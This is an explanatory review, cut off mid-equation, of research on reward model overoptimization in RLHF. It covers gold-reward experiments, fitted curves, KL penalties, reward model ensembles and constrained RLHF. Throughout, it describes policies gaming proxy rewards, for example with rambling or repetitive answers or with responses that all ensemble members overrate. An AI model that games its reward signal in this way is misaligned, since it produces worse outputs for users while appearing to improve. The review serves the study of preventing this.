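# Remedies for reward model overoptimization tested mainly with synthetic gold rewards

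## How a gold reward model is used to test a remedy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the core stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. People cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, training past some point makes the responses worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

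Some remedies for overoptimization combine the scores of several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. Others average the parameters of several reward models into one, or stop the policy from pushing the reward beyond a set threshold. In most experiments on these remedies, the experimenters scored the final responses with a larger reward model or an automatic metric instead of human judges, and treated that score as the truth.

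### From human comparisons to a proxy reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a clear early version of the method. They began with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one of each pair. The team then trained a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that gives one number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Training minimizes

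−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred summary has a much higher score than the rejected one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero.

In the last step, the team trained the language model, now called the policy, to generate responses with higher r. Because r stands in for human judgement, it is called a proxy reward, and the model that produces it is the proxy reward model. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the proxy reward model scores them, and PPO makes many small updates to the policy that raise the probability of high-scoring responses.

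Stiennon and colleagues did not use r alone. They used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − κ log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the current policy gives the response, π_init is the probability under the starting model, and κ is a weight. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term is known as the KL penalty. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a way to picture it: if a policy produces only those responses that fall in some subset of what the starting model produces, the divergence is minus the log of that subset's original probability. A policy confined to one-in-a-thousand responses is therefore 6.9 nats away from its start.

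According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more trustworthy. In practice, the penalty is spread over the tokens of a response, while the reward model's score is usually given once, at the end, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

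Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training at all. The starting model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the top one is returned. The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by reward and let u be a response's quantile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has u spread evenly over that range. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

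KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In best-of-n sampling, picking the best of four samples gives a KL divergence of 0.6 nats from the initial policy, the best of a thousand gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so computing power limits best-of-n experiments to fairly small divergences.

The derivation assumes that responses never tie or repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. In the paper's toy example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long responses that rarely repeat, but it can be well above the true value for short ones. For example, if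 the starting model gives the top-scoring response once in a thousand tries, the true divergence for best-of-60,000 is about 6.9 nats, while the formula gives 10.

### The synthetic setup

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would be expensive. Estimating one win rate to a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so a curve with twenty points takes about 50,000. The entire dataset released by Stiennon and colleagues has 64,832 comparisons. Fitting a law requires many such curves, and neighbouring points on a curve differ only slightly.

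In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost by replacing the people with a model.

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and defined its score as the truth. This is the gold reward model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the one with the higher score always became the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back a tenth for validation.
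3. On these labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, with PPO or with best-of-n sampling.
5. The gold model scored the results. The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold gain of 1 is thus one standard deviation.

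To test a remedy, a researcher keeps the gold model, the prompts and the starting policy fixed, changes how the proxy is trained or how its score is used in the optimization, and compares the new gold curve with the old one. Gold scores require only computing time, so the researcher can measure them at every stage of every run.

The labels in this setup are much less noisy than human labels. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs, whereas the gold model always labels a given pair the same way. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, saw noisier results, and went back to fixed labels. Later experiments have varied the label noise, the size gap between the gold and proxy models, and the range of optimization.

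A sample prompt from Gao and colleagues illustrates overoptimization and also shows that gold scores can differ from human judgment. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a rambling sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, although most people would have picked the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that single prompts are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

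Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. For instance, labellers may choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Similarly, if raters are too easily impressed by long, confident answers, a gold model trained on their ratings will tend to overrate those answers too, and a policy that exploits this will appear to improve. Because the gold reward is correct by definition, the experiment can't show whether a remedy makes this problem better or worse. Gao and colleagues also worry that the synthetic results might not carry over to real settings because reward models' scores are substantially correlated with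 one another.

### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β fitted separately for each method and each proxy. They arrived at these forms by trial, not by derivation. The best-of-n form did pass a real test, though: the team settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They concede that the reinforcement learning form probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

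The square root appears because the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and log n is roughly the KL divergence. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved more generally that if the true rewards of responses are independent normal variables, no policy within a KL divergence of K nats from its starting point can gain more than σ√(2K), however it uses the preference data. In the fitted curve, αd is the gain from selection and the β term is the loss as the proxy becomes less accurate. Gao and colleagues suspect that β mostly reflects responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

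The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from elementary calculus. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β,

and putting this back into the curve gives a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper's appendix labels α/2β as the maximum gold score; it is the place where the maximum occurs.) Take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak lies at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 samples, and the gold gain there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that d, and the fall beyond it is gentler.

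Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves bent down later and less. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. When Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt the setup with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), their best-of-n runs ended at 8.4 nats, while some PPO runs passed 150.

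The same general shape has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues repeated the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the height of the peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about as well. Neither study used human raters, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

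### Three meanings of "mitigates overoptimization"

A report of less overoptimization may mean that the gold curve reaches a higher peak, that it peaks later, or that it does not decline over the range the experiment measured. The best-of-n formula shows how one of these claims can be true without the others. The curves below are invented for illustration. The last column gives the gold gain at n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues tested.

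| Curve | α | β | Peak at d | Peak in nats | Gold gain at peak | Gold gain at n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Higher peak, same place | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Later peak, same height | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Higher and later peak | 1 | 0.167 | 3 | 9 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Neither of the last two curves falls before n = 12,500, so an experiment that ended there would show no overoptimization in either. The curve with the higher and later peak would start to fall at about 22,000 samples, and the other at about 24 million.

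The curve with the later peak of the same height is somewhat suspect. Stopping the unremedied run at 150 samples would have given a gain of 1.00, which is higher than any gain the remedy reaches within the measured range. The remedy's curve shows no decline and ends the experiment 16% above the unremedied curve, but comparing final scores counts whatever the baseline lost by running too long as a benefit of the remedy.

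Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is. The gold score shows this in a synthetic experiment, but real training has no gold score, and checking with people is slow and expensive. A method that only keeps the curve flat for longer could therefore be worth having even if it lowers the peak somewhat, because a badly chosen stopping point would do less harm. That would be evidence of a wider safety margin, but showing that the method produces better responses requires a higher peak.

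Coste and colleagues say their method "eliminates" overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and their curves support this up to 8.4 nats. They also report higher final gold scores for their ensembles.

### The KL penalty as the baseline

Since the KL penalty was already part of standard RLHF, a new remedy has to improve on it. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so the team left it out of all their other reinforcement learning runs.

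Gao and colleagues did not find that a higher KL penalty reduced overoptimization at a given KL distance, but they note signs that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It also comes from one set of runs at one model size, which can't settle the matter for PPO in general. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL distance. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each round of updates, which indirectly restrains the total divergence. Gao and colleagues do not know why this seems to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

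Coste and colleagues' results with a single reward model look compatible with the early-stopping account. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a penalty weight of 0.2 was enough to stop the gold score from declining, but it noticeably lowered the final score. A penalty strong enough to stop the policy before the gold score falls may well also keep it from reaching the highest score.

If the penalty only chooses a point on a fixed curve of gold reward against divergence, a remedy beats it by giving more gold reward at the same divergence. Ending with more gold reward than an unpenalized run, or than a run with one arbitrary penalty weight, is much weaker evidence. The strength of the baseline also depends on how the weight is set. One method tested in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically resets the penalty's reference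 model to the current policy. The paper also includes a baseline that keeps the reference model fixed and reduces the penalty weight in steps during training. This baseline did notably better than a constant weight, though not as well as the resets, so a remedy compared only with a constant penalty may have been tested against a weaker baseline than necessary.

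## Gold-scored experiments on reward model ensembles

Some of a reward model's errors arise by chance during training. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds may agree closely on ordinary responses but give very different scores to an unusual one. Training a policy against a single reward model pushes it towards whatever that model overrates. If several models score each response, most of them have to overrate it before it earns a high reward.

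Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble and each model a member. Coste and colleagues describe their study as the first to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They tested three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward, and later experiments mostly use the same rules.

### Combining the members' scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k members give to the same response. Mean optimization uses their average as the reward:

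R_mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k.

Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the lowest score:

R_WCO = min(r₁, …, r_k).

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) starts from the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R_UWO = R_mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i − R_mean)².

The coefficient λ weights the variance of the scores. Coste and colleagues call WCO and UWO conservative because both lower the reward when the ensemble members disagree.

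The scores below are invented, with five members and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | UWO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
| B | 5.0, 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.55 |
| C | −0.2, 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.55 |

Four of the five members rate B a little below A, but one gives it 5.0. That score raises B's mean to 2.4, above A's 2.0, so mean optimization would train the policy to write B. A scores higher than B under the minimum (1.9 to 1.6) and under the variance penalty (about 2.0 to 1.55).

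Response C's scores mirror B's, with four members scoring it around 3 and one scoring it −0.2. Its variance is the same as B's, so UWO gives both the same reward. WCO gives C a much lower reward than B, because under WCO one low score is enough to make the reward low.

The conservative rules, WCO and UWO, are right to reject B only if the member that scored it highly is wrong. If B is an excellent answer that the other four members underrate, both rules still reject it. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that WCO can reduce performance somewhat for this reason.

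Under UWO, the ranking also depends on λ, and A scores higher than B only when λ is above about 0.24. With λ = 0.1, which Coste and colleagues used in some of their PPO runs, B would score higher, at 2.23 to A's 2.0.

Both conservative rules also need the ensemble members to score on a common scale, because otherwise their minimum or variance means little. Reward scores have no natural zero, so one member's scores could all happen to be three points lower than the others'. That member would then supply the minimum almost every time, and WCO would amount to training on a single reward model.

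Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are related to one formula:

R_β = −β log[(1/k) Σ exp(−r_i/β)].

They derive the formula by imagining an adversary who can shift weight towards low-scoring members but faces a penalty for doing so, with β setting the size of the penalty. When β is very large, the adversary leaves the weights unchanged and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives UWO exactly, with λ = 1/(2β).

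However, the scores for B are far from normally distributed. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the full formula gives B a reward of 1.96 and C a reward of 1.26, while UWO gives both 1.55. For B, 1.55 is lower than any single member's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members could justify it. UWO therefore penalizes a response too much when one member overrates it, which is the case UWO was meant for, and too little when one member scores it well below the others. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

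Their paper is purely theoretical, and its suggestion for choosing λ looks doubtful. They propose setting β equal to the KL penalty weight, though they allow that the two could differ by a constant factor. A KL weight of 0.01 worked well for Coste and colleagues. That would make λ equal to 50, but the λ that worked best in their best-of-n runs was 0.5.

### Five members that differ only in seed

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They built proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from the same family. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the developers of AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for RLHF research, had trained on human preferences.

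The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The team then made a second version of the dataset in which they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree with one another about that often. (Random flips are a crude imitation of human disagreement, which tends to be concentrated on particular kinds of response.)

Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and made five passes through the same comparisons. The seed changed only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues considered it a mistake to split the data among the members, because reward models trained on less data had higher validation loss and performed worse. The drawback is that all five members learned from the same flipped labels. The trained models agreed with held-out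 labels 60–75% of the time.

The team ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours, and trained with PPO for 3,000 steps. The baseline was the average result of optimizing against each of the five members separately, so the ensemble had to beat a typical member, not just one that happened to do badly.

### Gains in best-of-n sampling

With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%, though Coste and colleagues give the largest gain as 70% in their abstract. Mean optimization led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but gold scores under worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) did not decline up to the largest n tested in best-of-n sampling.

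The clean-label result is limited evidence that ensembles prevent overoptimization. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n sampling at the values of n they could feasibly run, and they used noisy labels in one comparison to make it more visible. If the gold score hardly declines with a single reward model over this range, an ensemble can't gain much by preventing the decline. The 30% gain probably comes mostly from ranking responses more accurately. Averaging several noisy scores improves ranking even without a penalty for disagreement, and the mean ensemble also showed a gain.

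Part of the 75% gain with noisy labels arises because single reward models had passed their peaks by n = 12,500. A percentage gain also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. Coste and colleagues calculated how often the ensemble's chosen response had a higher gold score than a single model's choice. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the figure was 58.3% for WCO, 58.2% for UWO and 57.8% for the mean. The 75% gain thus corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. Mean optimization, the only rule whose curve turned down, was practically level with the others at the end of the experiment.

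The individual members' curves are stronger evidence for ensembles than the averages are. Some of the five reward models overoptimized and others didn't, although they differed only in their seed. Validation loss did not predict which ones would. The member with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. A developer who trains one reward model therefore has no obvious way to tell whether it will overoptimize, and using all five avoids having to choose one.

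### PPO still needed a KL penalty

In PPO without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules, WCO and UWO, reduced overoptimization and ended with higher gold scores than the alternatives, but they did not stop gold scores from declining. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large.

Coste and colleagues summarize this result with varying confidence. In the abstract, they write that conservative ensembles outperform a single reward model in PPO, but their list of contributions adds "typically". The safest wording to rely on is in the results, where they write that WCO and UWO match or outperform the single model at every penalty weight, with the clearest advantage at small weights.

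The main PPO comparison gave the baseline a fair chance by using the penalty weight with the best final gold score for each method. A developer without a gold model couldn't choose the weight this way. The chosen weight was 0.01 in every case except the mean with noisy labels, where it was 0.1. This comparison used three PPO seeds, while most of the other PPO curves come from one.

Penalizing disagreement seems to matter more in PPO than in best-of-n sampling, judging by the win rates in the table. These are the percentages of comparisons in which each ensemble beat a single reward model on gold score, with a quarter of the labels flipped.

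| Proxy size | Optimization | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In PPO with the smallest proxies, the mean was no better than a single reward model (50% would be a tie), and UWO was about eight points ahead of the mean. In best-of-n sampling, UWO and the mean were less than four points apart at either proxy size. The larger gap in PPO makes sense if PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, into responses where the ensemble members' scores diverge more.

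Coste and colleagues also measured how far the members diverged during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under mean optimization, but only by about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, the variance started much lower and nearly tripled under mean optimization, while UWO again kept the increase small. They interpret this to mean that mean optimization lets the policy exploit any member that overrates a response, and that UWO's penalty prevents it.

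The growth in variance under the mean supports this account. The low variance under UWO is weaker evidence, because UWO directly rewards the policy for keeping variance low. The policy could do this by writing responses that every member overrates equally, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the members' scores alone can't rule this out. The rise in gold scores is better evidence that UWO helped.

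The ensembles also kept their advantage when the team flipped 35% of the labels. With noisy labels and a KL penalty weight of 0.01, they stayed near their best gold scores even when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Coste and colleagues conclude from this longer run that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which seems too strong. A policy trained with a KL penalty tends to settle at some distance from its starting point, so the extra steps don't necessarily optimize it much harder against the reward models.

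The paper's sample answers include replies to a request for the nearest airport to Seattle. After PPO against a single reward model, the policy repeated over and over that Seattle–Tacoma airport is a major hub. The policies trained with WCO and UWO were far less repetitive, and Coste and colleagues consider their answers strong. But the WCO answer placed the airport 43 miles away and listed an aquarium in California among the local attractions, and the UWO answer placed it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer's figure of 10 miles was the closest. Ensemble training evidently removed the rambling but left factual errors, which no reward model could have fixed entirely because a 1.4-billion-parameter model stores few facts.

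### How many members, and how large a penalty

Gold scores improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but hardly changed with a fifth. Coste and colleagues recommend four or five. For UWO, most reasonable values of λ gave similar results, so they suggest that developers may not need to tune it. This is useful if it holds elsewhere, because tuning λ properly would require the true reward.

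The benefit persisted with larger reward models and with more training data. Even with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, about the size of the policy, WCO and UWO beat a single reward model by a non-trivial margin. Policies changed more slowly against these large proxies, so the team doubled PPO training to 6,000 steps, and the advantage was clearer after the longer run. Coste and colleagues conclude that the benefits of ensembles and larger reward models add up, so developers can combine the two.

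They also argue that an ensemble needs fewer resources than a larger reward model, since the latter requires a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning an existing one several times. This is true of training the reward models, but during PPO every member of the ensemble has to stay in memory and score every response.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tried to avoid that cost. A reward model consists of a large network, the backbone, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small linear layer, the head, which turns those numbers into a score. Ahmed and colleagues gave one backbone three heads, each with its own random starting weights, and trained everything together. The reward was the lowest of the three scores:

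R = min(h₁(f(x, y)), h₂(f(x, y)), h₃(f(x, y))),

where f is the backbone and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the heads. Three separate models of the size they used would have 3.9 billion parameters in total. With a shared backbone the total stays at about 1.3 billion, because a head adds only a few thousand.

Such heads might not disagree usefully. They use the same features and are trained on the same labels, so training pulls them towards the same answer wherever the data determines one. Differences from their random starting weights can persist only in directions that the training data leaves open. The heads may therefore disagree where it helps, since overoptimization also tends to happen on responses unlike the training data. But if the backbone fails to represent something, such as whether a claim is true, none of the three heads can account for it.

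Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea with models from OPT, another openly released family. The policy and the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. The prompts were Alpaca instructions, and the label noise was 25%. They compared PPO against a single reward model, a full ensemble of three models and the three-headed model, averaging each over three seeds. The gold score rose and then fell with the single model. The three-headed model largely prevented the fall and reached a gold score similar to the full ensemble's.

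The comparison with the full ensemble depended on training time. The three-headed model needed one epoch, but each member of the full ensemble got three. When the separate members were trained for only one epoch, the full ensemble did not prevent overoptimization, so having several members is not enough if each one is undertrained. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the shared backbone copes better with features that the data leaves undetermined, but they did not test this.

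The choice of three members also rests on a misreading. Ahmed and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues for the claim that a fourth or fifth member brings no gain, but Coste and colleagues did find a gain from the fourth. The full ensemble in this comparison was therefore probably too small, which made it easier for the three-headed model to match.

The experiment shows that three heads can replace three full models with little loss in gold score, for one proxy size, one kind of prompt and one gold model. The gold model is larger than the proxies but has the same architecture and similar pretraining. If OPT models in general overrate some kind of response, the gold model will tend to overrate it too, and neither curve will fall. A second gold model from another family would have been a useful check. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had already found on summarization tasks that disagreement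 between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues think the result may be different for open-ended instructions.

### Less favourable results since 2025

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a version of this setting with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the team trained a new reward model. By the fourth round they had four reward models to combine.

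Averaging the four scores gave no significant gain over using the newest reward model alone. Training one reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked better. With 160-million-parameter proxies instead of 70-million-parameter ones, both mean optimization and worst-case optimization (WCO) improved substantially and came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round.

Each member of these ensembles was trained on responses from a different policy, unlike five copies with different seeds. The oldest member had been trained on nothing like the current policy's output. This could explain why the small ensembles added so little. For a developer who can collect new labels, the practical result is that the labels helped more when used to train one model than when used to train separate members.

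Ensembles have also served as baselines in papers that propose other remedies. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used larger models than Coste and colleagues: an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. They report that most of their baselines, including four-member ensembles with WCO and UWO, still overoptimized. They attribute this to responses outside the training data that all the members overrate.

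This agrees with the earlier results more than it seems. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate baseline, which suggests that they ran their ensembles without one, and performance with Coste and colleagues' ensembles also declined in PPO without a penalty. The comparison is a reason not to rely on an ensemble alone, but it doesn't show how well an ensemble with a small penalty would do at this scale.

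Ono, Ackermann and colleagues report worse results for UWO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained policies with Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that raises the probability of a response when its reward is above the average for the same prompt. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows the percentage of policy responses that the gold model rated above a human-written reference. TL;DR is the Reddit summarization task that Stiennon and colleagues used.

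| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | UWO, three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

On AlpacaFarm, training against a single reward model made the policy worse. UWO avoided the damage but produced no real improvement, and both policies finished within about a point of where they began. On summarization, UWO did worse than the single reward model with all four policies, and it left the Pythia 1B policy well below its starting point.

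Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models, so the ensemble had about the same total capacity as the single model. This comparison is sensible for someone with a fixed amount of memory, but it is harder on the ensemble than Coste and colleagues' test, in which every member was as large as the single model. Smaller members can't fully explain UWO's results, because using larger ones did not improve its performance with Pythia 1B on summarization. Careless tuning doesn't seem to have weakened the baseline either, since the team chose the settings for every method by gold win rate. But four of the six UWO results come from a single seed, so the smaller gaps could be partly due to chance.

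The task may matter more than any of these factors. Coste et al., Ahmed et al. and Wolf et al. all used Alpaca instructions, and Ono et al.'s ensemble did better only in comparisons that used them too. Disagreement between reward models trained with different seeds makes an ensemble useful on those instructions, but it may predict errors in summaries poorly. If so, subtracting it from the reward would mostly add noise.

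## Gold-scored experiments on constrained RLHF and other limits on the proxy reward

A developer can limit how far training raises the proxy reward instead of changing the reward itself, as ensembles do. If true quality starts to fall once the proxy reward passes a certain value, the developer can train the model to reach that value and stay there.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this value the proxy point. They focus mainly on rewards with several components, such as one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores safety. Developers usually add the components together with fixed weights. But each component may stop being a good guide at a different stage of training, so no single stopping time suits all of them, and weights that work well for one length of training may work badly for a longer one.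 Their method, constrained RLHF, finds a proxy point for each component, then trains the policy to reach all of these points while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

### A true score made of automatic metrics

The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. GPT-2 read a snippet of a conversation and wrote the next utterance. The reward had two components that each compared this utterance with the one in the transcript. METEOR scores how well the words and phrasing match, with credit for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both utterances in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise. Neither component is a reward model trained on preferences.

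The true score was an average of six other automatic metrics:

S = ½ [(SacreBLEU + ROUGE-2 + BLEU)/3 + (U + V + L)/3].

SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference. U and V measure diversity by counting different three-word sequences across the outputs, and L is the length of the longest output. The team rescaled each metric so that its range in their preliminary runs became 0 to 1.

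The experiment used neither human ratings of the outputs nor a learned gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues write that they wanted a metric for which Goodhart's law would hold with both rewards, and that they did not intend to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constrained training finds and holds a peak that the team made sure existed, but not whether people would prefer the resulting dialogue.

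The metric gives some reason to doubt that they would. BLEU and SacreBLEU are nearly the same measure, and the longest output determines a sixth of the score. The trained policies all had BLEU scores around 0.003 out of 1, so GPT-2's replies shared very little wording with the references. Rescaling then turned tiny differences in BLEU into a substantial part of the true score.

### Locating the proxy points

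To find the proxy points, the team trained policies with PPO on one component at a time, without a KL penalty and with five seeds for each. They plotted the true score against each component's value. For both components, the true score rose and then fell.

Two proxy points found separately may not be the right pair, because the components can interact. Suppose the true score is

G = x + y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy,

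where x and y are the gains in two proxy rewards (an invented example). With y held at zero, G peaks at x = 1, and by symmetry the separate proxy point for y is also 1. But a policy that reaches both points gets G = 0.5, which is no better than raising one reward alone. The best pair is x = y = ⅔, where G is 0.67. The last term is responsible, since it makes each further gain in one reward less valuable when the other is already high.

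Moskovitz and colleagues looked for a joint optimum by fitting a surface to the true scores from all ten runs, as a function of both rewards. They took the surface's highest point as the pair of proxy points. This pair differed from the one they had found separately, and policies trained towards it got higher true scores. The surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients, so it could easily fit noise. The team masked regions with little data to limit this, and they describe the procedure as purely heuristic.

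### Training towards the thresholds

Let v_i be the policy's average score on component i and θ_i the proxy point for that component. Constrained RLHF solves

minimize KL(π, π_init) subject to v_i ≥ θ_i for every i.

Unlike in standard RLHF, the reward only has to reach a target, and training minimizes the divergence.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the weights during training. The policy maximizes

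−KL(π, π_init) + Σ μ_i (v_i − θ_i),

and after each batch the multipliers change by

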